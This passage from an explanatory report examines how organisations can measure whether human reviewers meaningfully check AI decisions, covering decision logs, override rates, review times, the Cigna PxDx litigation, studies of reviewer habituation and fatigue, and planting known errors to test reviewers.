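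| The reviewer is independent of the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Someone can stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

A training certificate would not satisfy the first condition, because the indicator measures what the reviewer can do. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This holds only if that person has seen enough cases to have encountered some errors. The paper does not test whether organisations that do well on these indicators catch more mistakes. The EDPS says that standard measures of oversight are still urgently needed, and it also wants regular external audits of how much staff depend on a system.

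### A record for each decision

In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision. Nobody could measure the review from a note such as "a caseworker reviewed this case". The table gives an invented entry for the man whose payroll record counted one month's wages twice.

| Field | Invented entry | What the office cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and model version | Case 4417; model 3.2 proposed a refusal | Tell a change in the reviewer from a change in the AI |
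| What the reviewer saw | Proposed refusal, confidence 94%, one-line reason, links to payroll record and payslip | Tell evidence she missed from evidence she never had |
| First view, where taken | Eligible | Measure how far the AI's answer moves her |
| Decision | Changed the refusal to an award | Count overrides and see what they changed |
| Reason | Payroll record counts March twice | Find faults that recur; tell corrections from uses of discretion |
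| Time | 26 hours in the queue; 5 minutes 40 seconds of active review | Tell a slow review from a long wait |
| Evidence opened | Payroll record, payslip | Check whether she looked at what contradicted the AI |
| Assignment | Selected for high risk; random choice of reviewer | Compare reviewers; estimate errors in the cases nobody reviewed |
| Later outcome | Employer confirmed the lower income | Estimate detection and wrong-override rates |

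Recording the model version also has a legal use. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision. An office that has updated its model since a refusal can do this only if it knows which version it used. It should also save the screen as the reviewer saw it. Otherwise, a payslip that arrived a week after the decision would look like evidence the reviewer had ignored.

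For tasks that aren't urgent, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, which makes automation bias easier to detect. In an invented example, a caseworker gives a first view on 200 cases, disagrees with the AI on 20, and then switches to its answer on 15 of those. A log of final decisions would show 195 approvals, without separating those 15 from the 180 she agreed with from the start. If the AI later proves wrong on 9 of the 15, she was right to disagree on those nine but approved the errors anyway. Recording first views takes time, so the office might ask for them only on a random sample of cases. Reviewers may read a file more carefully when they have to decide first, so the sample may make ordinary reviewing look better than it is.

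A record of only the final decision can mislead. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about whether officers were judging for themselves. Records of officers' initial judgments and of later outcomes would help an auditor decide between these explanations.

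Requiring a reason only for overrides can discourage reviewers from overriding. Asking for a short reason for approvals as well, picked from a list with room for a comment, treats both decisions equally. It also records why the reviewer approved, which is useful when an approval turns out to be wrong.

Active time is hard to measure. If a log stores only when a case arrived and when it was decided, a file that waited overnight seems to have had a sixteen-hour review. Counting only the minutes when the reviewer is typing or scrolling in the open file can undercount, because it leaves out a phone call to the employer or a pause to think. The office should record each time the reviewer opened the file, left it, returned and decided, so that an analyst can try more than one definition of active time. A record that the reviewer opened a payslip doesn't prove she read it, but if she never opened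 it and its figures appeared nowhere else on her screen, she cannot have compared it with the payroll record.

The office needs to record how each case was assigned to a reviewer, which is easy to forget because it happens before the review starts. If supervisors give the hardest files to the most experienced caseworker, she may miss more errors than a beginner and still be the better reviewer. The office also needs to record why each case reached the gate. On the invented day, about 34 of the 360 reviewed cases contained errors, so if the office pooled them, the AI would appear to be wrong more than 9% of the time, although its true error rate was 3%. If the record shows which 40 cases were chosen at random, an analyst can count each one as representing 42 of the 1,680 cases not picked for risk. The field that records why a case was reviewed can also identify planted cases, provided that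 the reviewer can't see that label.

The later outcome is the hardest field in the log to fill. Appeals reveal only some kinds of error, because a person whose claim was wrongly refused may appeal, but one who was paid too much has little reason to complain. The office can also have a second caseworker work out the right answer for a random sample of finished cases, without seeing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. The log should note where each outcome came from, since a successful appeal and a second caseworker's opinion are not equally strong evidence.

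### Reviewers as employees

A log of every document a caseworker opens also records her work, so data protection law protects her as well as the applicants. Under the GDPR, an employer must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways. Article 13 requires the employer to inform people when it collects data from them. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), reports that the Dutch regulator also found a breach of this article. Before logging starts, the benefits office should tell its caseworkers what the log will contain, what it is for, who can see it and how long the office will keep it. The office can tell them that some cases are tests without revealing which. If the stated purpose is to improve the gate, managers should not later use the log to check someone's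 lunch breaks.

Scores from the log can also lead to automated decisions about reviewers. In one of the ICO's examples, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay based on predicted productivity, with no meaningful human involvement. If the benefits office automatically cut a caseworker's pay whenever her detection rate fell, it would owe her the same safeguards it owes an applicant.

Punishing people on the basis of the log also makes the log less reliable. If the office disciplines anyone who spends less than three minutes on a file, reviewers can leave files open, and if it counts opened documents, they can click on every link. The numbers will improve, but the office won't be able to tell whether anyone is reading more carefully.

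Penalties for wrong overrides do more direct harm. Under the earlier invented costs, a missed error costs £500 and a wrong override £100. Suppose a caseworker has 100 files, sees a one-in-five chance that the AI is wrong in each, and cannot find out more. Overriding all of them would correct 20 errors, saving £10,000, and spoil 80 correct decisions, costing £8,000. The office would gain £2,000, but she would have 80 wrong overrides on her record. If her manager counts these against her, she will approve the next 100 files. The EDPS says more generally that staff can use their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system.

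Targets can have the same effect without any threat. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. But policies and targets put volume ahead of accuracy, so anyone who checked each notice carefully would have looked slow, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

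A manager still has to act when a reviewer never opens a file. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the causes of a failure before blaming the person nearest to it. In the benefits office, that would mean checking the caseworker's workload, her screen and the instructions she received, and then going through the files with her. If she had the time and the evidence and still approved everything unread, the office can treat it as a matter of conduct, but a person rather than the software should make that decision.

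## Reading approval rates and review times

With little extra work, an organisation can use a log like this to measure how often each reviewer overrides the AI and how long each review takes. These measures are popular because managers can calculate them without knowing the right answer to any case. They can show that a reviewer needs a closer look, but they don't measure how many errors that reviewer catches.

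### What an override rate mixes together

The override rate is the share of all cases that the reviewer overrides. (The approval rate is the remainder, so it gives the same information.) It adds correct overrides to wrong ones:

override rate = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

In the invented example, reviewer A overrides 160 wrong decisions and 196 correct ones, or 3.56% of 10,000. Reviewer B overrides 60 wrong decisions and 294 correct ones, or 3.54%. Their override rates are almost the same, although A catches 100 more errors. More data would hardly help, because each would have to review about 15 million cases before the gap between their rates reached three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and even then the gap would not show who was better at the job. Someone who rejected 3.5% of the files at random would also have almost the same rate, but would catch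 only about 7 of the 200 errors.

When AI errors are rare, a reviewer's overturn rate depends mostly on how often the reviewer overturns correct decisions. If 2% of decisions are wrong, catching all of them instead of none raises the rate by only 2 percentage points. Overturning 5% of the correct decisions instead of none raises it by 4.9 points.

An office that knows *q* can still draw some conclusions from the override rate. Reviewers must override an error to catch it, so *h* is at most the override rate divided by *q*. A reviewer who overrides 0.5% of cases when 2% are wrong therefore catches at most a quarter of the errors. An override rate above *q* must include some wrong overrides. A reviewer who overrides 10% of the same cases overturns at least 8% of the correct decisions. But an override rate of 3.5% on those cases is compatible with any detection rate from zero to 100%.

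The office needs *q* for the cases that the reviewer received. If a new version of the AI made half as many errors, A's override rate would fall from 3.56% to about 2.8% even if A worked in the same way. A would override 9.8% of the files that the benefits office picked for high risk, about 10% of which contain errors.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Doctors often dismiss prescribing software's warnings about dangerous drug combinations. A needless warning counts as a wrong decision by the software, so dismissing it is a correct override. In an invented example, the software gives each of two doctors 1,000 warnings, 900 of them needless. A careful doctor dismisses 882 needless warnings and 3 useful ones. A doctor who clicks most warnings away from habit dismisses 797 needless ones and 88 useful ones. Both dismissed 88.5% of the warnings, but the second ignored 88 real dangers.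 If an independent check confirms that 90% of the warnings are needless, the hospital also has a software problem that retraining the doctors won't solve.

### Low rates when overriding is difficult

Approval rates are also difficult to read because an adviser may approve a result without agreeing with it. In the Polish job-seeker system described earlier, staff entered answers from an interview and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a publication on internet rights. The total determined a person's profile. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, puts 2% of Poland's unemployed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Two of the three profiles could exclude people from some programmes unless the caseworker changed the result, according to a project summary from NCN, Poland's public funder of basic research. But HIIG says the rules made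 it difficult to change a person's profile.

An adviser who doubted a profile might therefore have left it alone, which would have appeared in a log as an approval. But the government's own evaluation found that 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. These answers don't provide an error rate, because a profile can be useless without being wrong.

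Outsiders had trouble estimating *q*. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that the law did not explain how the software assigned profiles. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the algorithm by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, adds that because access to such systems is restricted, it is often unknown whether their statistical models were applied correctly. Without *q*, nobody can tell whether a low override rate means that advisers missed errors or had few to find. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law which data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap the system.

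### Comparing reviewers who get similar cases

Comparisons between reviewers are most useful when the software assigns cases at random. Everyone then receives about the same share of errors and difficult files, and the office can calculate how far chance alone would spread the override rates. If the group's rate is *p* and each reviewer has *n* cases, the standard error of one reviewer's rate is

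√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a group override rate of 3.5% and 500 cases per reviewer, the standard error is 0.82 percentage points. Limits three standard errors either side of the group rate run from about 1% to 6%, or from 6 to 29 overrides. The average reviewer would have 17 or 18. A reviewer with only 2 is far below the lower limit, and someone whose true rate matched the group's would have 2 or fewer only about three times in a million.

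That reviewer's record deserves a closer look, starting with ordinary explanations. She may have handled only renewals that month, or made her corrections on a screen that the log doesn't cover. If no such explanation holds, a colleague should work through a sample of her approvals, because about 10 of her 500 cases probably contained errors and she cannot have caught more than two.

Narrower limits would detect smaller differences but also produce more false alarms. An office that checks 40 reviewers every month makes 480 comparisons a year. By chance alone, one or two of them would fall outside limits set at three standard errors, and more than 20 would fall outside limits set at two.

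Even wide limits can mislead when a reviewer has few cases, because they rely on an approximation that works poorly for small counts. For 50 cases, the formula gives a lower limit of minus 4.3%, which is useless because a rate can't be negative, and an upper limit of 11.3%, which makes 6 overrides look abnormal. Under the binomial distribution, which gives exact chances, a reviewer who overrides at the group's rate has a (1 − 0.035)⁵⁰ chance of making no overrides in 50 cases, or 17%. The chance of 6 or more is 0.8%, about six times what a three-standard-error limit should allow on one side. With an exact limit, 8 would be the lowest count treated as abnormally high. By the same standard, a reviewer with no overrides is abnormal only after 186 cases. For 500 cases, the exact limits are close to the approximate ones, with 7 to 31 overrides counting as normal instead of 6 to 29.

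Very large counts make the limits so narrow that ordinary differences in judgement could put many reviewers outside them. With 50,000 cases each, the limits would run from 3.25% to 3.75%. Chance would no longer explain a difference that fell outside them, so the office would have to decide whether it was big enough to matter.

None of these limits would pick out reviewer B. In 500 cases, A and B would each make about 18 overrides on average, which is in the middle of the range. The limits also compare reviewers only with their colleagues, so if everyone approves everything unread, the group's override rate is zero and nobody stands out. They don't show whether one reviewer is changing over time, which requires a comparison with that person's earlier record.

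### When some reviewers get harder cases

Many offices give difficult files to specialists, so a fair comparison of reviewers has to allow for case mix, the kinds and difficulty of cases each reviewer receives. One way is to calculate how many overrides the group as a whole would have made on a reviewer's cases.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 15% of applicants have several employers. The group overrides 12% of the AI's decisions about them and 2% of its decisions about everyone else, for an overall rate of 3.5%. Reviewer C specialises in applicants with several employers, and reviewer D mostly handles the rest.

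| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with one employer | 100 | 450 |
| Applicants with several employers | 400 | 50 |
| Overrides expected at the group's rates | 2 + 48 = 50 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| Actual overrides | 40 | 18 |
| Override rate | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Actual overrides divided by expected | 0.8 | 1.2 |

C overrides a little less often than her colleagues do on similar cases, although her unadjusted rate of 8% is well above the 6% limit and would suggest that she is too quick to override. The office checks whether the gap could be chance by adding *np*(1 − *p*) for the two kinds of applicant and taking the square root, which gives a standard error of 6.6 overrides for C. Her 40 overrides are about one and a half standard errors below the expected 50, which is not unusual.

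This method adjusts only for differences that the log records. If a supervisor gives C the files that look troublesome without recording why, her expected number will be wrong. The office should also use only facts that were fixed before the review. If reviewers label a case "complex" after deciding to override it, adjusting for that label would hide the difference the office wants to find. When many features matter, some groups of cases become too small to give reliable rates. A regression model can instead estimate the chance of an override for each case. Assigning even part of the queue at random avoids much of this work.

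An adjusted rate still compares a reviewer with the group's habits. Reviewer C may override less often than her colleagues because she misses errors or because they override too many correct decisions.

### What review times can show

A very short review can be stronger evidence than an unusual override rate, because there is a limit to how fast anyone can read a file. The office can measure that limit by asking several experienced caseworkers to find the deciding facts in files of different lengths, and noting the fastest time in which anyone gets them right. Suppose this takes 50 seconds for a payroll record and a payslip, and three minutes for 20 pages of bank statements. A caseworker who approves either file after 8 seconds of active time has almost certainly not checked the AI's decision against the documents, unless she had already read them. The office should therefore total her active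 time across every occasion she opened the file. It should also exclude cases that need no reading, such as withdrawn claims. A review that exceeds the minimum is much weaker evidence that she did check the documents, since a file can stay open unread.

An average review time can hide approvals that were too quick. If a reviewer approves nine files after ten seconds each and leaves a tenth open for 58 and a half minutes, her average is six minutes, which is what the benefits office planned for a proper review. Her median is ten seconds, which would reveal the problem. But a reviewer who spends six minutes on 60% of her files and five seconds on the rest has a median of six minutes. A chart of all her times would show two peaks. A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, helps because a few very long reviews would otherwise squeeze the short ones together.

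Two peaks may only mean that the reviewer handles two kinds of file, so the office should look at short and long files separately. It should also separate approvals from overrides. An override often takes longer because the reviewer has to fill in forms, and that time should not be counted as examining evidence. It is also a warning sign if a reviewer takes no longer to approve a 40-page file than a two-page one.

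Batch approvals need separate treatment because their recorded review times can be misleading. If a reviewer can tick 50 cases and approve them with one click, the software may record 50 reviews that took no time, or credit each case with all the minutes since the previous click. She might have spent two hours reading the files before she clicked, but you can check this in the log only if it recorded when she opened each one. Fifty approvals in the same second would be hard to defend if she opened no files and the approval screen showed none of the evidence.

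Long review times are harder to interpret. Even when they exclude the wait in the queue, they may include time lost to slow software or an idle screen. One remedy is to stop counting after five minutes without activity, then check whether a cut-off of two or ten minutes changes the conclusions. If it does, the measure depends too much on the cut-off to be used for comparing reviewers.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

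A dispute over review times has reached the US courts. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each treatment with the conditions for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the treatment and diagnosis didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

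Working hours provide a check on review times that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure. A scorecard seen by ProPublica listed 121,000 denials for one doctor in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had an average of just under ten seconds for each. This assumes the count is right. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecard showed total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

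Cigna disputes the report. On its website, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and uses software to match codes, with no algorithms or AI. The review happens after treatment, and the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

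The two sides therefore disagree about what the doctors had to read as well as how long they took. Ten seconds might be enough to compare two codes with a familiar policy, but not to read a patient's records. Those records can change the decision. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, then paid for after an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary. One case isn't enough to show how often the denials were wrong, and neither is the number of successful appeals, because an internal document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

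Cigna also says that the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. Those claims never reached the doctors, so the figure doesn't describe their work. The override rate at this gate is the share of proposed denials that doctors refused to sign, and neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives it.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because its doctors used the software. The judge answered that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible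 claim, not whether their account was true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm".

The case is still open. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million members. Both sides have proposed 11 January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna's response (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

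## Tracking how reviewers change over months, sessions and runs of cases

An office can see whether reviewers are changing by comparing each one's override rate with that person's earlier rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that over a year one caseworker's rate falls from 5% to 4% and another's from 2% to 1%, a fall of one percentage point for each. Subtracting the old rate from the new one cancels out anything that stays the same about a person, such as a strict temperament, because it affects both rates.

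This also avoids mistaking staff turnover for a change in how reviewers behave. If the two caseworkers handle equal numbers of cases and the stricter one leaves, the group's override rate drops from 3.5% to 2%, although neither has changed how they review.

The comparison doesn't control for other things that change over time, such as the AI version, case mix or queue length. It is also noisier than a single rate, because chance affects both periods. With 500 cases in each period and an override rate of about 3.5%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so a fall from 3.5% to 2.5% could easily be chance.

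### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares programmers' later reviews of AI coding agents' work with their earlier ones. An agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, to a project's code repository on GitHub, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or only comment. The data cover 11,429 reviews in public repositories between January and July 2025, by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

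Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record into an early and a late half and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. When they split the records into tenths, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviews that only commented therefore fell from about 61% to 52%, which accounts for more than half of the rise in approvals.

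Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines of code). The average fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time may be waiting, so the increase doesn't show that anyone read more slowly.

Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. These figures are weak evidence about individuals, because the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, or about eight in each half. With halves that small and an approval rate of 30%, chance alone would give the changes a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 25 points. The study is good evidence that the average changed, but not of which reviewers were responsible.

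To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those by people. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for the agents. If reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, both rates would have risen. However, this comparison tracks reviewers as a group, because only 26 had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods to be compared individually. The paper also doesn't explain why approval of human-written code fell.

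### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. Or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit (habituation).

Waiting time and approval were barely correlated, although the longer waits fit both the workload explanation and Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, in which congestion makes reviewers check less. Yu and colleagues favour habit under growing workload as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with stable rates wrote about as many as before.

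That evidence is weaker than it looks, because more approvals and fewer comments could come from better code as well as from careless reading. A reviewer who reads good code carefully will approve it and have little to say.

Other checks also fail to rule out better code as the explanation. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, but code can improve without changing length. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but all the main agents received updates during 2025 and could have improved together.

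Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't measure code quality over time, so its approval rates could reflect either better code or worse reviewing. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all pull requests are good, and reviewers approve 50% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, for an overall approval rate of 30%. That rate would rise to about 37% if the share of good pull requests rose to 67% and reviewers behaved exactly as before. It would also rise to about 37% if code quality stayed the same and reviewers began approving 24% of the bad pull requests.

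A later paper on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), slightly weakens the habit explanation. Individual comments did not become shorter, less varied or less technical as reviewers gained experience. Approvals rose gradually, with no sudden switch to approving everything. A model that compared the meaning of each reviewer's early and late comments detected a shift, but this may be because reviewers were discussing different code. When used to detect late-stage reviewing, the model scored 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "late".

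Tracking defects in the approved code would help settle the question. An organisation could also mix early and late approvals, remove the dates, and ask other reviewers to check them for errors.

### Fatigue within a session

A reviewer can also change over the course of a day. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known study of parole hearings in which judges were much more likely to release prisoners in the morning or just after a meal break. The study treated the order of cases as effectively random and attributed the pattern to mental exhaustion.

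Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, re-examined the Israeli hearings, obtained data on 12 more days, and interviewed lawyers and a parole judge. They objected that the cases were not heard in random order. If prisoners with weak cases tend to appear just before a break, releases will fall at that point even if the judges are no more tired than when they started. Other critics argued that the effect was too large to be believed. According to Andersson and colleagues, an unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts have had mixed results.

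Andersson and colleagues tested whether fatigue changes how nurses at a Swedish medical advice line rate the urgency of callers' needs. Calls reach the nurses in nearly random order, so tired and fresh nurses receive the same kinds of case. Between 1 pm and 5 pm, nurses near the end of a morning shift, who had worked an average of 6.5 hours, take calls alongside nurses who had worked an average of 0.6 hours. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before they saw the main data, which covered 231,076 calls. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and choose their usual rating more often. They found neither effect, and comparisons of calls before and after breaks gave the same result. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

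An earlier set of calls had shown a time-of-day pattern that looked like fatigue. The researchers rejected time of day as a measure because patients who call at different hours may have different problems. A benefits office that plots overrides by the hour faces the same difficulty if, for example, it releases new claims at nine and renewals after lunch. It could shuffle the queue and compare reviewers who are starting their shifts with those who are finishing, using cases from the same hour.

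*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) could measure accuracy, which the nurses' ratings did not allow, because the researchers knew which women had developed cancer within three years. The study covered 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman read without a 20-minute break, the experts' time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. They still found as many cancers and raised fewer false alarms, though a manager who saw only their speed and recall rate might suspect rubber-stamping.

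In part of the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on, so a run of easier cases at the end can't explain the change. A Norwegian study found a similar fall in false alarms but also a small drop in cancers found. Mammogram readers in England set their own pace and breaks, so the result may not apply to a caseworker who has to clear a queue by noon. Tests with planted errors have found that detection can fall in long coding sessions.

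### The pull of the previous decision

A reviewer's decision on one case can affect their decision on the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied American asylum judges, who receive cases at random within each court and take them in order of arrival. A judge who had just granted asylum was up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject the next applicant than one who had just denied it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the order of cases reversed about 2% of decisions. The effect was stronger after longer runs of the same decision.

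The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result due, such as expecting tails after four heads. After granting several claims, a judge who thinks this way starts the next file leaning towards a refusal. Chen and colleagues can't rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak because the one before it was strong.

Chen and colleagues couldn't tell from the asylum data which decisions were wrong, so they also used an experiment with loan officers in India, where the researchers had randomised the order of the files and knew how good each loan was. Among officers who approved and rejected loans at fairly similar rates, and whose pay didn't depend on accuracy, the order of the files reversed up to 9% of decisions. The effect was weaker when officers earned more for accuracy and when they spent longer on a file.

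This tendency works against rubber-stamping at a review gate, but it doesn't improve the review. After 40 approvals, a caseworker may override the next doubtful file partly because an override feels overdue. If cases arrive in random order, an office can check for this by comparing the override rate right after an approval with the rate right after an override. A difference would suggest the last file is affecting the next decision. The tendency may be weaker where reviewers approve nearly everything, since Chen and colleagues found it mostly among people whose decisions were more evenly split.

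### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards.

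Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were just as able to tell targets from harmless images when targets were rare, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity, *d′*, and a decision threshold called the criterion, *c*. In terms of a reviewer's detection rate *h* and wrong-override rate *f*,

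*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Reviewer A from the earlier example has a *d′* of about 2.9 and a *c* of about 0.6. Suppose A's threshold rises by 0.5, an invented amount, while sensitivity stays the same. Both *h* and *f* then fall.

| Reviewer A, 10,000 decisions, 200 wrong | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
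|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 63% |
| Wrong-override rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors missed | 40 | 73 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 196 | 52 |
| Wrong outcomes | 236 | 125 |
| Cost at £500 per missed error and £100 per wrong override | about £40,000 | about £42,000 |

A makes about half as many mistakes as before, but those mistakes cost slightly more in total because missed errors are expensive. A higher threshold can therefore make sense when errors are rare, and whether it does harm depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

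The size of the effect in real work is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and most reviewers don't get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without it, people do the opposite and start to include milder examples in a category as it becomes rare. A caseworker who hardly ever sees a serious error might start overriding decisions for trivial discrepancies.

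The cause is also uncertain. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to mind wandering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that two remedies tried by Wolfe and colleagues, having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly, did not help. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection but also caused more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reduced the effect by mixing in known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had been right. The benefit depended on how often the known targets were of the same kind as the ones people had to find.

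These findings come from people looking at images, and a caseworker comparing a payslip with a payroll record may behave differently. Still, an office has reason not to assume that reviewers who catch a given share of errors when 10% of decisions are wrong will catch the same share when only 1% are. As the AI improves and errors become rarer, reviewers could get worse at catching those that remain.

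### What a hundred approvals in a row can show

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and flagging long runs of approvals for a second look. The flag is easy to program, but long runs are common when reviewers approve most cases.

Suppose a reviewer reads every file carefully and approves 97% of them, and each decision is independent of the others. From any given starting point, the chance of 100 approvals in a row is

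0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

That sounds unusual, but 1,000 decisions offer many starting points. A run of at least 100 can begin at the first case, or after an override at any of the next 900. The expected number of such runs is therefore

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 900 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3

A careful reviewer has about a 79% chance of setting off the alarm at least once in 1,000 decisions. In an office with 40 such reviewers, about 32 would set it off within 1,000 decisions each. To cut the false alarms to about one per 100 reviewers, the office would have to set the alarm to go off only after about 255 approvals in a row. Real queues can produce even longer runs of approvals from careful reviewers, for instance when a batch of simple renewals arrives together.

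The alarm also discards information, because a single override resets it to zero. A running tally can use every decision. Suppose the office wants to detect a drop in a reviewer's override rate from 3% to 1%. An approval is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it adds ln(0.99/0.97), or about 0.02, to the tally. An override is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts ln 3, or about 1.1. One override therefore cancels about 54 approvals. If the tally is never allowed to fall below zero, a long good record can't hide a recent change. The office can choose the alarm level by simulating careful reviewers and seeing how often they would trigger it.

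Reviewers can get around a streak alarm more easily than a tally. Someone who knows that the alarm sounds after 100 approvals in a row can override the 99th case, and may overturn a correct decision just to avoid a conversation with a manager.

A long streak of approvals is more worrying when review times are very short, but checking those approvals may still not show whether the reviewer reviewed the cases carefully. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that 100 decisions contain no errors to find.

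## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An office can test whether a reviewer catches errors by planting some in her queue. A planted case has a known right answer, and the reviewer handles it like any other case. The office can then count the errors she misses as well as those she catches.

### How to run the test

The best errors to plant are ones the AI has really made. If the office takes them only from past overrides, it will collect the kind of error its reviewers already catch, so it should also use successful appeals and blind second reviews of random cases, which supply errors that reviewers missed. Two experienced caseworkers should then separately work out the right answer for each file. If they disagree, the office should drop the file, because it would otherwise mark a defensible judgement as a miss.

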